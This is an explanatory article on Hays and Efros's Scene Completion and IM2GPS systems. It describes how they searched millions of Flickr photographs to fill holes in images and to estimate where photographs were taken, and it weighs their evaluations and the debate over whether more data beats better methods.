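# Scene Completion and IM2GPS: what Hays and Efros did with millions of photographs

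## Scene Completion (2007): filling holes with pieces of other photographs

Scene Completion and IM2GPS are computer vision systems that James Hays and Alexei Efros built at Carnegie Mellon University in 2007 and 2008. Given a photograph (the query), each system searches millions of photographs from the picture-sharing site Flickr for the ones that look most like it. Scene Completion uses pixels from these matches to fill a hole in the query, while IM2GPS uses their map coordinates to estimate where the query was taken. Neither system contains a program for recognising a roof or a beach, yet both worked surprisingly well. Many people took this as evidence that more data can beat a better model.

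To measure how alike two photographs are, programs compare their descriptors, which are lists of numbers that summarise the images. Comparing the photographs pixel by pixel works badly because a small movement of the camera changes nearly every pixel. The distance between two descriptors is used as a measure of how different the images are. If one image has the descriptor (3, 5) and another has (4, 1), adding up the absolute differences gives a distance of 1 + 4 = 5. This is the L1 distance. Some programs add up the squares of the differences instead, which gives 17 here. The stored image at the smallest distance from the query is its nearest neighbour, and a program that needs more candidates takes the k nearest. Scene matching is this kind of search with a descriptor that summarises the layout, texture and colour of the whole picture.

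### Image completion before 2007

Image completion, or inpainting, means filling a missing region of a picture so that nobody can see the change. The region might be a scratch on an old print or a garbage truck that spoils a photograph of an Italian piazza. A program can try to recover what should have been there if it has another record of the same place, such as a video or a second photograph. Otherwise it has to invent something plausible, as Scene Completion and the methods it competed with did.

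Early inpainting programs spread the colours at the edge of the hole inwards, using equations from the physics of heat flow. This repairs scratches well but turns large holes into blur. Texture synthesis programs copied small pieces of the surrounding picture, which works for grass or gravel but breaks the many lines and boundaries in real photographs. Criminisi, Pérez and Toyama (2004), in *Region Filling and Object Removal by Exemplar-Based Image Inpainting*, reproduced both textures and lines through copying alone by filling the hole in a carefully chosen order.

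Their program looks at square patches, 9 × 9 pixels by default, centred on the edge of the hole. Each patch's priority is the product of two numbers. The first, confidence, is the average reliability of the patch's pixels, where an original pixel counts as 1 and an empty one as 0. A patch with 45 of its 81 pixels known has a confidence of about 0.56, and the program gives that value to the pixels it then fills in, so confidence falls towards the middle of the hole. The second number measures how strongly an edge in the picture, such as a shoreline, runs into the hole at that point. The program takes the patch with the highest priority, finds the most similar patch elsewhere in the same picture, copies the missing pixels from it, and repeats. In a small photograph of a bungee jumper who covered 12% of the frame, it removed the jumper in 18 seconds and continued the shoreline and the edge of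 a house across the gap.

Criminisi and colleagues acknowledged that their method cannot handle curved structures or account for which objects are in front of others. They also acknowledged a limit that matters more here, which is that the method gives no reasonable result when the picture has no patch similar to the missing one. If the hole covers the entire roof of a house or the sky, the picture has no roof or sky left to copy. Even when the picture has something usable, copying it can make the edit obvious. For example, filling the gap left by one building with the building next door produces two identical buildings.

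Hays and Efros concluded that, except in easy cases, one picture does not hold enough data to fill a hole in it. Wilczkowiak and colleagues had already filled holes from several photographs in 2005, but a person had to pick the photographs. Other groups had assembled pictures from databases in which people had labelled the regions. Hays and Efros wanted to use a huge collection without anyone labelling or picking the photographs.

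### The collection and the search

Hays and Efros presented the system at SIGGRAPH, the computer graphics conference, in *Scene completion using millions of photographs* (2007). They published a revised text under the same title in *Communications of the ACM* (2008), and Hays described the system again in his doctoral thesis, *Large Scale Scene Matching for Graphics and Vision* (2009). The accounts differ on a few details. The settings and timings below come from the 2008 version, and the seam formulas, which that version leaves out, come from the thesis.

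The collection held about 2.3 million different photographs, or 396 gigabytes. Roughly half came from thirty Flickr groups for landscape, travel and city photography, with names like "urban fragments" and "rural decay." The rest came from searches for words such as "travel" and "river." Hays and Efros removed duplicates and anything smaller than 800 by 500 pixels. Many photographs came with text, but the system never used it. The collection was hardly a random sample of the world's pictures, because Flickr's users had already sorted it by subject and, to some extent, by quality.

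For the descriptor they took gist, which Oliva and Torralba (2001), in *Modeling the shape of the scene*, had designed to recognise a kind of place without recognising any object in it. Computing it takes three steps:

1. Run a set of filters over the image. Each filter responds to edges of one direction and one scale, from fine detail to broad shapes. Hays and Efros used 6 directions at 5 scales, so 30 filters.
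2. Lay a coarse grid of 4 × 4 cells over the image.
3. In each cell, average the strength of each filter's response.

That gives 6 × 5 × 16 = 480 numbers. A beach has long horizontal edges around the middle rows and very few edges at the top, while a street of tall buildings has strong vertical edges down both sides. Hays and Efros also shrank the image's colours to the same 4 × 4 grid, which added three colour values per cell, or 48 numbers.

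Gist is a crude summary. A classifier that Oliva and Torralba trained on gist correctly sorted pictures into eight kinds of outdoor scene 83.7% of the time on average, which is good for a method that never looks for objects but far from understanding a picture. Two pictures can also share a layout and have little else in common. Oliva and Torralba's later paper, *Building the Gist of a Scene* (2006), includes a blurred image that viewers confidently describe as a street, but the sharp version shows that the buildings are furniture.

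Hays and Efros knew this, and their answer was the size of the collection. They trusted a match only when the distance was very small, and a very small distance is likely only if the collection is big enough to contain a near twin of the query. (With ten thousand photographs the results had discouraged them, and with a million they improved dramatically.)

The hole complicates the comparison, since the query has no valid pixels there. The program gives every grid cell a weight *w* in proportion to how many valid pixels it contains. A cell that the hole covers entirely counts for nothing, and a half-covered one counts half. The gist distance between the query and a stored photograph is then

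distance = Σ *w* × |gist of query − gist of photograph|

summed over all 480 numbers. A colour distance comes on top, and gist contributes about twice as much as colour to the total. (In the thesis Hays describes squared differences instead of absolute ones, with the colour and each scale of gist contributing about equally.)

Each query has its hole in a different place, so the search uses different numbers from the descriptors each time. This rules out the usual shortcuts for searching large collections, which compress the descriptors or sort them in advance. The program has to compare the query with every photograph it has, which means comparing more than a billion pairs of numbers. It keeps the 200 best-matching scenes and discards the rest, over 99.99% of the collection.

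Searching for whole scenes before patches saves time, but more importantly, it helps avoid patches that fit the edge of a hole and make no sense in the picture. A direct search of two million photographs would find many such patches. A car roof can continue the outline of a hillside, and pavement can look so much like water up close that a hole in it gets filled with swimming ducks. The risk grows with the collection because every added photograph is another chance for a false match. Methods that used only a single picture might give dull results, but they could not add an unrelated object, such as an elephant in a back yard. Restricting the search to scenes with the same overall layout removes most of the risk. In a photograph of a similar street from a similar height, whatever is in the lower left corner probably belongs there, so the program can find sensible content without any representation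 of what that content is.

Hays and Efros called scene matching the most important element of the method, and said that without it the completions would rarely make sense. The extra photographs helped because the method first used a well-chosen descriptor to find similar scenes. With naive patch search, the same photographs might well have made the completions worse.

### Fitting the piece into the hole

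The program next lines up each of the 200 scenes with the query. It takes the band of pixels within 80 pixels of the hole's edge and slides it over the candidate scene, trying every position at three sizes (0.81, 0.90 and 1). For each placement, it adds up the squared colour differences and multiplies this sum by the distance the scene has to move. The two layouts should already roughly agree, so a good fit that needs a large shift is probably an accident.

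Simply pasting the hole-shaped piece would leave a visible outline. Hays and Efros let the program choose its own seam, the line where the query stops and the borrowed piece begins, even if that means throwing away some good pixels around the hole. Each pixel *p* gets a label *L*(*p*), either "exist" (keep the query's pixel) or "patch" (take the borrowed one), and the program looks for the labelling with the lowest total cost:

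*C*(*L*) = Σ *C*d(*p*, *L*(*p*)) + Σ *C*i(*p*, *q*, *L*(*p*), *L*(*q*))

The first sum runs over single pixels. Labelling a pixel inside the hole "exist" costs an enormous amount, because there is nothing there to keep. Labelling a pixel "patch" where the borrowed scene does not reach costs just as much. For every other pixel, keeping it is free and replacing it costs

(*k* × distance from the hole)³, with *k* = 0.002.

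At 50 pixels from the hole the penalty is 0.1³ = 0.001, at 100 pixels it is 0.008, and at 500 pixels it is 1. The position of the seam can therefore vary near the hole with little penalty, but the penalty for a pixel ten times as far away is a thousand times as large. Hays found the value of *k* by trial.

The second sum runs over pairs of adjacent pixels *p* and *q*. A pair adds nothing if both pixels have the same label. If the labels differ, the seam passes between them, and the pair adds the gradient of the difference between the two pictures at that point, or how sharply the difference changes from one pixel to the next. A standard algorithm, the graph cut, finds the labelling with the lowest total. The pixels are like knots in a net, and each string is as strong as the amount added by separating the two knots it joins. The algorithm finds the strings with the least combined strength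 that must be cut to free the hole from the part of the picture that has to stay.

Scene Completion chooses the seam by minimising the gradient of the difference between the two pictures, rather than the difference in brightness itself, because the next step is Poisson blending. This technique keeps the differences between neighbouring pixels within each piece and solves for new colours that reproduce them as closely as possible without a jump at the seam, so it hides a steady mismatch very well. Suppose the borrowed sky is 30 brightness levels lighter than the query's sky. A program that minimised brightness differences would avoid a seam through the sky, but the difference there is 30 everywhere, so its gradient is zero and blending hides it completely. If the seam instead cuts across a window frame that appears in only one of the pictures, the brightness may agree for most of the way,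 but the difference jumps at the frame, and blending smears the jump into a stain.

An earlier method by Jia and colleagues allowed for one constant shift in brightness, then minimised the remaining difference between the two pictures along the seam. Hays points out that no single shift works for many pairs of pictures. In one example, where a barn is pasted into a field, the best seam by that measure crosses many sharp edges and the blending leaves marks, while the gradient seam avoids them.

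Each of the 200 composites then gets a score with four parts: the distance between the scenes, the colour error in the band around the hole, the difference in the amount of texture there, and the cost of the seam. Hays and Efros scaled the parts to count about equally. The user sees the 20 composites with the best scores, about one page of image search results, and picks one. On a single processor of the time the whole process would have taken 74 minutes, 50 of them for scene matching, and Hays and Efros spread it over 15 processors to get an answer in about 5. (Hays gives much lower single-processor times in the thesis, 17 minutes in total.)

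### The user study

Papers on image completion had usually relied on a few attractive examples, but Hays and Efros ran an experiment. They chose 51 photographs in advance, none of them in the collection, and cut out regions that someone might want removed, such as storefronts or walls with graffiti. The holes were large, averaging 56,000 pixels in images of about half a million. This gave them three versions of each photograph: the original, the Scene Completion result, and a result from the earlier form of the patch-copying method, which Criminisi, Pérez and Toyama had published in 2003 as *Object Removal by Exemplar-Based Inpainting*.

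Twenty people each judged whether 51 pictures were real or fake. Each person saw 17 of each version and never saw the same photograph twice. They knew that some pictures were real but not how many. They had no time limit but knew they were being timed.

| Version | Judged real, with unlimited time | Marked fake within 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 87% | 3% |
| Scene Completion | 37% | 34% |
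| Criminisi and colleagues | 10% | 69% |

The differences are far too large to be chance, even with only 20 people. The first column is a harsh test, because people looking for fakes also mistake real photographs for fakes 13% of the time. Hays and Efros put more weight on the second column, arguing that if someone asked to spot fakes has not spotted one after ten seconds, a casual viewer probably never will. That seems fair for holiday pictures, but viewers still caught a third of the completions within ten seconds and nearly two thirds in the end. Hays and Efros themselves called the problem far from solved.

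The study cannot isolate the effect of the data. Scene Completion drew on 2.3 million photographs, while the method of Criminisi and colleagues used only the picture being repaired, but the two also differ in how they choose patches, cut seams and blend colours. According to Hays and Efros's slides for the 2007 talk, each Scene Completion picture in the study was also selected from 20 candidates, while the rival method supplied a single result. The 37% therefore reflects the program combined with a person's good taste in choosing among its results. Hays and Efros meant people to use it that way, but some of the gap may come from the choosing. Isolating the effect of the data would require running the same program on collections of different sizes and showing the results to the same viewers. Hays and Efros did compare different sizes, but they judged the results only by eye.

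In a footnote to his thesis, Hays points out another gap in the study. It measured whether the completed pictures fool strangers, but not how much of the original they preserve or whether the owner likes them. Both questions are relevant because the method can cut away good pixels.

### Where it fails, and Levoy's doubts

Some failures come from the last steps, when the borrowed piece has a different sharpness or grain and the seam shows. Others come from the search, when an unusual scene has no close match in the collection, and later steps can't fix this. The method also leaves partial objects, such as a person who stops at the waist, because it doesn't recognize objects and so can't tell where they end.

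The system also fails on plain, even textures, which are the easiest case for older methods. Viewers notice at once if a patch of gravel doesn't match the gravel around it, and another photograph is unlikely to contain an exact match. The picture itself contains plenty of matching gravel, which older methods can copy into the hole, so Hays and Efros suggested combining the two approaches.

Hays and Efros concluded from the successes that, although the number of possible images is effectively infinite, the number of scenes that differ in meaning might be small enough to collect them all. Many unsolved problems in vision could then be solved by brute force, by finding a scene similar enough to the query and copying the answer.

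Marc Levoy, a computer graphics researcher at Stanford, wrote the commentary that accompanied the 2008 version. In *Technical Perspective* (2008) he took the system as evidence for an idea that was then spreading through many fields, that simple learning algorithms often outperform sophisticated ones if the database is large enough. Machine translation was his other main example. He wondered who would use the thing, since people outside computing kept asking him why anyone except a "revisionist dictator" would remove a person from a photograph. (People do it constantly now, with neural networks that generate the missing pixels.)

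Levoy said "I'm doubtful" about collecting every scene. Features in natural scenes follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few are very common and the frequency of the rest falls off so slowly that the rare ones add up to a large share of the total. Doubling the collection therefore adds many more sunsets but only a few more of the unusual scenes that were missing. The failures on unusual scenes are what one would expect if he is right. His objection matters less for hole-filling than for the grand conjecture, because a completion needs only one decent match out of 200, and that match only has to be good around the hole.

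Levoy also thought that "could have been there" was very hard to define, and suspected that the problem might prove as hard as making computers as intelligent as people. Hays and Efros had no test for it that a computer could run, so they had to ask twenty people. The same difficulty affects the conjecture, because nobody can count the scenes that differ in meaning without first deciding when two scenes mean the same thing.

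## IM2GPS (2008): locating a photograph from similar photographs

Geolocation, estimating from a photograph's pixels alone where it was taken, is much easier to score than image completion. If the photograph has a geotag (a latitude and longitude attached by the camera or the owner), the error is the distance in kilometres between the estimate and the geotag. In *IM2GPS*, Hays and Efros (2008) used this task to find out how well the similarity of two photographs predicts how close together they were taken. Hays described the system at length in his thesis and added several tests he ran after the paper came out.

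It wasn't obvious that the idea would work, because distant places can look alike. In "spaghetti westerns", Almería, Spain, passed for the American Southwest. But even a vague description can exclude most of the planet. Knowing only that a picture shows a tropical seaside rules out more than 99.9% of the Earth's surface.

### Between landmarks and categories

Several groups were already locating photographs by recognising exact places. Their programs picked out small distinctive details in two pictures and checked whether they lined up geometrically, which would mean that both pictures showed the same building. This worked for a cathedral with thousands of photographs online but failed for a street that nobody else had photographed, and in 2008 whole cities were missing from the collections. More photographs wouldn't have helped much with the 300,000 square kilometres of cornfields in the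 United States, which all look alike.

Other researchers sorted pictures into a handful of categories, such as forest, desert and kitchen. A program can do this for almost any picture, but "forest" is a poor description of where a picture was taken. Hays also thought that researchers often chose their categories unscientifically.

Hays and Efros's program finds the photographs most similar to a given picture and uses their geotags to estimate where it was taken. Nobody has to tell it beforehand whether the picture shows a particular landmark or a general type of scene. For a picture of Notre Dame, many of the matches are other pictures of Notre Dame, so the estimate is precise. A picture of sand dunes matches photographs from many deserts, so the program spreads the probability over the dry, sandy parts of the world.

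### The database and the test set

Flickr had plenty of geotagged photographs, but people who geotag their pictures tend to geotag all of them, including those that don't help identify a place, such as pictures of a cat. Photographs with place names in their keywords are more useful, since few people label a picture of a cat "New York City." But names can be ambiguous (Georgia is a state and a country) or too broad ("Asia"), so Hays and Efros required both a geotag and a place name. Their list of names covered every country, continent and US state, the 200 most populous cities, and tourist sites such as Pisa and Nikko.

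About 20 million photographs met both conditions. Hays and Efros then discarded those with tags such as "birthday," "concert," "abstract" and "cameraphone," which left 6,472,304 photographs, or about a terabyte. The program doesn't use the keywords when it locates a picture, but Hays and Efros had relied on them to select pictures in which the place matters.

The collection was nearly three times the size of the one for Scene Completion. Even so, it averaged only one photograph for every 23 square kilometres of land, and most came from places where people live or go on holiday. Astruc and colleagues (2024), in *OpenStreetView-5M*, still describe the locatable pictures on sites like Flickr as mostly tourist shots, often with a Western bias towards famous landmarks.

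For the test set, Hays and Efros drew 400 photographs at random from the collection and removed by hand any that were abstract, black-and-white, heavily processed, blurred or noisy, or that showed easily recognisable people. This left 237. They also removed from the database every other picture by the same photographers. Otherwise, the program could have scored well by matching a tourist's picture of a square to another that the same tourist took ten seconds later.

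Selecting the 237 photographs by hand made the test easier than a random sample of the database would have been, although only about 5% of them show a recognisable tourist site and some contain hardly any clue to their location. Slides from a course at Georgia Tech, where Hays later taught, call the test set "237 Touristy Photos." An improved version of the system later located only 13% of 2,000 photographs that nobody had filtered this way.

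### Measuring similarity

Scene Completion had relied on gist and a little colour. For geolocation, Hays and Efros tried six kinds of descriptor:

- **Tiny images:** the photograph shrunk to 16 × 16 coloured pixels.
- **Colour:** a histogram, or table of counts, showing how much of the picture falls into each of 784 ranges of colour, regardless of position.
- **Texture:** a histogram of 512 small patterns called textons, which might separate kinds of vegetation or building material.
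- **Lines:** the angles and lengths of the straight edges, which help to separate cities from countryside.
- **Gist:** the descriptor from Scene Completion on a slightly finer grid of 5 × 5 cells, with the average colours on the same grid.
- **Geometry:** an estimate, on an 8 × 8 grid, of how likely each part of the picture is to be ground, sky or an upright surface.

The program compares colour and texture histograms using the chi-squared distance. In its usual form, this divides the squared difference between each pair of counts by their sum, then adds up the results. Counts of 1 and 3 contribute 4/4 = 1, while counts of 101 and 103 contribute only 4/204, or about 0.02. A small amount of an unusual colour can therefore add more to the distance than a slight change in the amount of blue sky.

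The program scales the distances from each descriptor to roughly the same standard deviation (a measure of spread) before adding them. The distances come in different units, and without scaling, the descriptor with the largest numbers would dominate the total. Computing the descriptors took about 15 seconds per photograph. The whole collection would have taken one processor just over three years, but a cluster of 400 processors finished it in three days.

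Gist, colour and texture were the most useful for locating a photograph. Colour surprised Hays by doing extremely well once the program discarded matches that were isolated on the map. Geometry was the least useful, because a path through a forest and a view down Wall Street can have the same arrangement of ground, sky and upright surfaces. The tiny images also did badly, so Hays and Efros dropped both and kept the other descriptors, which together did considerably better than any single one.

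### From matches to a location

The simplest rule is to find the nearest neighbour (1-NN) and copy its geotag. A single accidental resemblance can make the answer wrong, so Hays and Efros also tried finding the 120 nearest neighbours and choosing the place where they are most concentrated.

The program groups the matches by a method called mean shift. It places a window on the map around each match, with a bandwidth (roughly a radius) of 500 km. It moves the window to the average position of the matches inside and repeats this until the window stops moving. Matches whose windows end up in the same place form a cluster. The program ignores clusters with fewer than four members, which leaves 6 to 12 clusters containing about two thirds of the matches. Its answer is the centre of the largest cluster.

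An invented example shows how the two rules can give different answers. Suppose the query is a picture of a fjord in western Norway. The nearest neighbour shows another fjord 60 km away, so the 1-NN rule gives a good answer. But of the 120 neighbours, 26 come from the South Island of New Zealand, 19 from the coast of British Columbia and only 11 from western Norway. Another 24 belong to smaller clusters, and the remaining 40 are too scattered to form clusters. The largest-cluster rule therefore places the fjord in New Zealand. It would have given the better answer if the 26 matches had come from Norway and the nearest neighbour had been a Chilean lake under similar clouds.

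### How often it was right

The nearest neighbour lay within 200 km of the true location for 16% of the 237 test photographs, and the largest cluster for 15%. The difference is two or three photographs, far too few to show that either rule is better.

Hays and Efros (2015), in *Large-Scale Image Geolocalization*, a book chapter that revisits the system, give the accuracy of the 1-NN rule at other distances:

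| Distance from the true location | Share of test photographs |
|---|---|
| Within 64 km | 12% |
| Within 200 km | 16% |
| Within 750 km | 25% |
| Within 2,500 km | 50% |

Most of the answers within 200 km of the true location were also within 64 km, so when the program was right, it often had the right city. But the worst third of its errors were nearly as large as those from random guessing.

"Chance" here means the probability that a photograph picked at random from the database lies within 200 km of the query. This averages 0.97% for the test set, so the program, at 16%, did about 16 times better. In the abstract of *IM2GPS*, Hays and Efros wrote "up to 30 times better than chance," and Carnegie Mellon University (2008) put that figure beside the 16% in *Carnegie Mellon System Estimates Geographic Location of Photos*. The two figures don't fit, because 16% is 30 times chance only if chance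 is about 0.53%. The abstract gives no calculation, and "up to" may refer to some other distance or task. The better figure to quote is 16 times, which Hays uses in his thesis and he and Efros use in the 2015 chapter.

Some of the individual matches were sensible and others were absurd. The program matched a narrow street in Barcelona to streets in Mediterranean villages rather than to American alleys. It also matched the Sydney Opera House to a hotel in Mississippi, and the Eiffel Tower at dusk to both the Statue of Liberty at dusk and other pictures of the Eiffel Tower.

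Hays argued that the right place was usually among the 120 matches and that the difficulty was in picking it out. According to the 2015 chapter, at least one of the 120 was within 200 km for 75% of queries. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 120 random photographs would include at least one that close about 69% of the time if each had a 0.97% chance. The real figure would be lower, because the chance varies so much from place to place. Stronger evidence comes from allowing the program six guesses, one for each of its six largest clusters. The best of the six was typically less than 500 km off, about a quarter of the error from six random photographs.

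### The objection about popular places

Carnegie Mellon announced the system on June 18, 2008, and readers of the technology site Slashdot criticized it the same day in the comments under Barence (2008), *Computer Scientists Scour Your Holiday Photos*. One reader noticed that the map of the database showed only about six cities in red. Another pointed out that if all the pictures came from six cities, a blind guess would be right one time in six, or 16.7%, which is slightly better than the program. Hays heard the same concern from the computer scientist Dan Huttenlocher and others, and called it the most common one about IM2GPS.

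The arithmetic on Slashdot was wrong because the map used a logarithmic scale, which makes heavily photographed places look less exceptional than they are and is a poor guide to their share of the database. About 4.9% of the database lies within 200 km of London, 4.3% within 200 km of New York and 3.1% within 200 km of San Francisco. Adding Paris, Chicago, Tokyo and Barcelona brings the total to only about a fifth of the database.

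A stronger version of the objection is that a program that ignores the picture and always answers "London" should be right about 4.9% of the time, five times as often as a random guess. Vo, Jacobs and Hays (2017), in *Revisiting IM2GPS in the Deep Learning Era*, later adopted this as their baseline and called it practically the best possible without looking at the picture. One Slashdot reader had jokingly suggested guessing a point halfway between London and Paris. The cities are about 340 km apart, so this point is within 200 km of both, and by Hays's counts it might be right 6 or 7% of the time. IM2GPS's 16% is still clearly better than these guesses, but by a factor of two or three rather than the sixteen by which it beats a random guess.

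To remove the advantage of popular places, Hays built a second test set. He divided the globe into regions about 400 km across and took one photograph from each of the 955 regions that had at least ten photographs. Always answering "London" would probably be right for one or two of the 955 at best. To test whether the program was just recognising broad categories, he used a NASA land-cover map to put every photograph into one of nine, such as city, forest, savanna, or snow and ice. He then worked out how often a guesser would succeed if it always knew the query's category and picked a random photograph from it.

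| Method | Original 237 photographs | 955 evenly spread photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Random photograph | 0.97% | 0.13% |
| Random photograph from the correct category | 2.09% | 0.36% |
| IM2GPS, nearest neighbour | 16% | 2.3% |

The program beats both guessers by a wide margin on both sets. On the even set, its lead over chance is about the same as before (Hays says 16 times, though the rounded figures give nearly 18). Similarity between pictures therefore helps to locate them, beyond what the habits of tourists and the difference between a forest and a city can explain. But the nine categories are very broad, so the test doesn't show by how much the program would beat someone who could tell, say, a European city from an Asian one.

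Despite the sixteenfold relative improvement, the absolute result on the even set is terrible. The program located about 22 of the 955 photographs, and none across large regions of South America, Africa and Central Asia. Even when any guess within 750 km counted as correct, it located only 4.15%.

Hays blamed a lack of photographs from these places more than an excess from London. A distinctive scene can still be matched in a thinly photographed country, but a generic picture of the Brazilian rain forest has many more matches in Hawaii and Thailand than in Brazil. Clustering makes this worse, because a fixed 500 km window groups four matches in England but may leave twenty in South America too scattered to form a larger cluster. He tried a method whose clusters can stretch over sparse areas, but its accuracy within 200 km was lower on all of his test sets. Taking fewer pictures from popular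 places would reduce the bias somewhat, but Flickr had too few geotagged pictures from the rest of the world to remove it.

### How much came from landmarks

The program might also have succeeded by recognising particular places, which other researchers could already do. Hays checked the successful 1-NN matches and found that 58% showed the same physical scene as the query. Many of these scenes weren't landmarks in the ordinary sense. They included an aircraft in the Smithsonian, an Apple store in New York and a bridge in Portugal.

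The other 42% of successes were 16 photographs, or about 6.7% of all the queries. A guesser with perfect knowledge of categories would locate about five of the 237 on average, so luck is an unlikely explanation for 16. But the blind guess between London and Paris might also achieve roughly 6.7%. That comparison is somewhat unfair to IM2GPS, because the blind guess's figure includes landmarks and the 6.7% for IM2GPS leaves them out. Still, the original test set offers only modest evidence that IM2GPS can usefully locate a photograph without a picture of the same place. The even set doesn't settle the matter, because Hays didn't report how many of its 22 successes were same-scene matches.

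Hays and Efros had hoped the program would also pick up subtle clues in landscape, vegetation and architecture. In the 2015 chapter they admit they rarely saw this, even with better descriptors and some machine learning added. They attribute the system's advantage over people to its large visual memory, rather than any ability to relate the look of a scene to its location. This fits the count of landmarks. Much of the benefit of the six million photographs came from one of them already showing the place.

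### Using the matches without a single location

For some purposes the program only needs to find the right sort of place. Hays and Efros looked up the matches' locations on maps of population density, elevation and land cover, and averaged the values to get an estimate for the query. If the matches for a picture of a desert are in Utah, Morocco and Namibia, the picture's location is uncertain, but all three places are dry and thinly populated.

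They measured this with a test that separates urban from rural photographs. Using a map of light pollution, they labelled the half of the test photographs from the brightest places as urban and the rest as rural. Some pictures of flowers and forests counted as urban because they came from near a large city. The program ranked the photographs by the light pollution at their estimated locations. The area under the ROC curve, a standard score for such rankings, is the probability that a randomly chosen urban photograph ranks above a randomly chosen rural one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. IM2GPS scored 0.82 with all 120 matches, 0.74 with the nearest neighbour alone and 0.71 with the largest cluster.

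## The dispute over data and better methods, 2008 to 2011

Hays and Efros's conjecture about collecting every scene went far beyond filling holes and locating photographs. In the abstract of *Scene Completion Using Millions of Photographs*, they wrote that "the space of semantically differentiable scenes is actually not that large." Two photographs show similar scenes in this sense if they share a rough layout, a camera position, similar materials and the same kind of situation. (In Hays's example, a scene might be one where you could find a hairdryer but not an airplane.)

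In his thesis, Hays wrote that "brute force image matching will not solve all of computer vision," because several people in motion can be arranged in so many ways that no collection will contain a close match to a photograph of them. Matching could identify the general kind of scene, but other methods would have to work out the poses and shapes.

The thesis is also inconsistent about how much of the space of scenes the photographs cover. Hays says in the introduction that scenes can be sampled densely, but in the conclusion he says that several million images are too few for this. There he makes a weaker but much more believable claim, that the methods succeed because the scenes people are likely to photograph are far fewer than the scenes that could exist. People choose attractive subjects and upload the results they like, so he warns that the methods might not work on pictures that a robot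 took at random.

### What more photographs did

The most famous evidence is the improvement in Scene Completion from "very discouraging" results with ten thousand photographs to good ones with a million. Hays and Efros reported only these two sizes, so it is unclear whether quality jumped at some threshold or rose steadily between them. Hays later got better completions using the 6.5 million photographs of IM2GPS, but he also used its richer descriptors, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of data and method.

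IM2GPS provides a proper measurement of the effect of database size. Hays ran the nearest-neighbour rule on smaller and smaller samples of the database and counted how often the answer fell within 200 km of the true location. With 90 photographs, the program did no better than chance, about 1%. Accuracy rose slowly but steadily to 16% with the full database, roughly doubling between 600,000 and 6 million photographs. It hadn't levelled off, though that doubling amounts to only about 19 more correct answers out of 237.

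Hays took the steady rise as evidence that the matches were getting more specific. A program that only had to tell forests from cities would need a few thousand examples and gain little from more. That seems right, but matches can become more specific in two ways. The program may find a better example of the same kind of place, as the claim about scenes predicts, or it may find a picture of the same place. Most of the successes were of the second kind, so the curve supports the general claim less strongly than it appears to.

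Another project tested the idea with far more images. Torralba, Fergus and Freeman built Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, by entering some 70,000 English nouns into image search engines. Each picture's label was the noun that had found it. They used nearest neighbours to recognise objects, classify scenes, add colour to black-and-white pictures and work out which way up a picture should go. According to Hays, they found this simple approach competitive on many tasks, but in many cases each equal gain in performance required multiplying the data. If going from 800,000 to 8 million pictures adds five points of accuracy, for example, the next five points take 80 million and the five after that take 800 million. (Hays writes that the data must grow "logarithmically," but he evidently means exponentially, since he adds that collections much larger than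 80 million would be hard to build.)

Hays blamed the tiny pictures for much of this. A picture of 32 × 32 pixels has hardly any texture, and a program that compares raw pixels treats many meaningless differences as important. Yet people recognise cars in such pictures better than the best programs of the time did at full resolution, so the pictures held enough information, but the programs lacked a good way to use it. Hays's defence of large collections therefore depends on having better descriptors to search them with.

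Tiny Images also showed a drawback of collecting pictures that nobody checks. In 2020, Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported that its labels included racist and misogynistic slurs. Torralba, Fergus and Freeman withdrew the collection, explaining that it was too large, and its pictures too small, to screen reliably by hand.

### What better methods did with the same photographs

Hays next kept the six million photographs and changed the method to fix two weaknesses in the descriptors. Cropping a picture, or tilting the camera enough to move the horizon, changes the gist descriptor a great deal, so the search misses good matches. Hays pointed out that this effectively makes the database smaller. The old descriptors were also poor at recognising the same building from another angle.

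For the first problem, he computed gist over an image window that tends to centre on the horizon, and he made separate colour and texture histograms for the ground, the sky, upright surfaces and vegetation. For the second, he used SIFT, which describes the small area around a distinctive point, such as the corner of a window, in a way that changes little when the camera moves. The program sorts these areas into "visual words," groups of similar-looking details, and counts how often each occurs. A vocabulary of 1,000 words captures general texture, while one of 50,000 can pick out the details of a particular building.

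Hays combined the new descriptors with lazy learning, which means training a classifier only when a query arrives, on the photographs most similar to it. He adapted the idea from a method by Zhang, Berg, Maire and Malik. Separating all photographs of London from all photographs of Tokyo is very hard, because both cities contain offices, parks, restaurants and much else. If the query shows the inside of a subway carriage, the program only has to separate London's carriages from Tokyo's, which may be easy. The program works as follows:

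1. It finds 2,000 rough matches using the original descriptors.
2. It ranks these again using all the descriptors and keeps the best 200.
3. It groups the 200 by location, using mean shift with a bandwidth of 200 km. This typically gives 30 to 60 clusters.
4. It measures the distance between every pair of the 200 photographs.
5. For each cluster, it trains a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary leaving the widest gap between two groups. Here the groups are the photographs in the cluster and all the others.
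6. It gives the query a score from each classifier, picks the cluster with the highest score and answers with the average position of its photographs.

The score of cluster *c* for the query *q* is

score = *b* + Σ *w* × (*M* − distance from *q* to the photograph)

summed over the 200 photographs. *M* is the largest distance between any two of the pictures, including the query, so a photograph at that distance adds nothing and a close match counts heavily. Training sets the constant *b* and a separate weight *w* for each photograph. The weights let photographs in the cluster count for it and photographs outside count against it.

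Lazy learning lets the program choose a smaller cluster. In the earlier example of the Norwegian fjord, the program only counted matches, so it chose New Zealand, with 26, over Norway, with 11. With lazy learning, it could choose Norway if the query shared some feature with the Norwegian matches, such as red wooden houses, that separates them from the New Zealand ones.

Hays tested the changes on 2,000 photographs drawn at random from the database, without removing the hopeless ones. These are the shares within 200 km:

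| Method | Original descriptors | All descriptors |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | about 6.3% | 8.85% |
| Lazy learning | 10.65% | 13.75% |

The new descriptors alone added about 2.5 percentage points, lazy learning alone added about 4.4, and the two together added about 7.5. Some of the gain from learning came from grouping the matches. With all the descriptors, choosing the largest cluster among the best 25 matches gave 10.75%, the best result from simple counting, and the trained classifiers added 3 points to that.

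Better methods more than doubled accuracy without any new photographs, and the last tenfold increase in photographs had also doubled it. The two figures come from different test sets, but they suggest that the better methods improved accuracy about as much as ten times the data. Neither could replace the other. Lazy learning can only choose among places that the search has found, and the improved program was still "nearly hopeless" in regions with few photographs unless the picture showed a distinctive landmark.

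Hays also tried to estimate the position of the horizon in a photograph by searching for similar scenes. He labelled the horizon in 6,500 photographs by hand and copied the answer from the nearest matches, but the estimates were too inaccurate to use. Although millions of photographs were available online, few had the label he needed.

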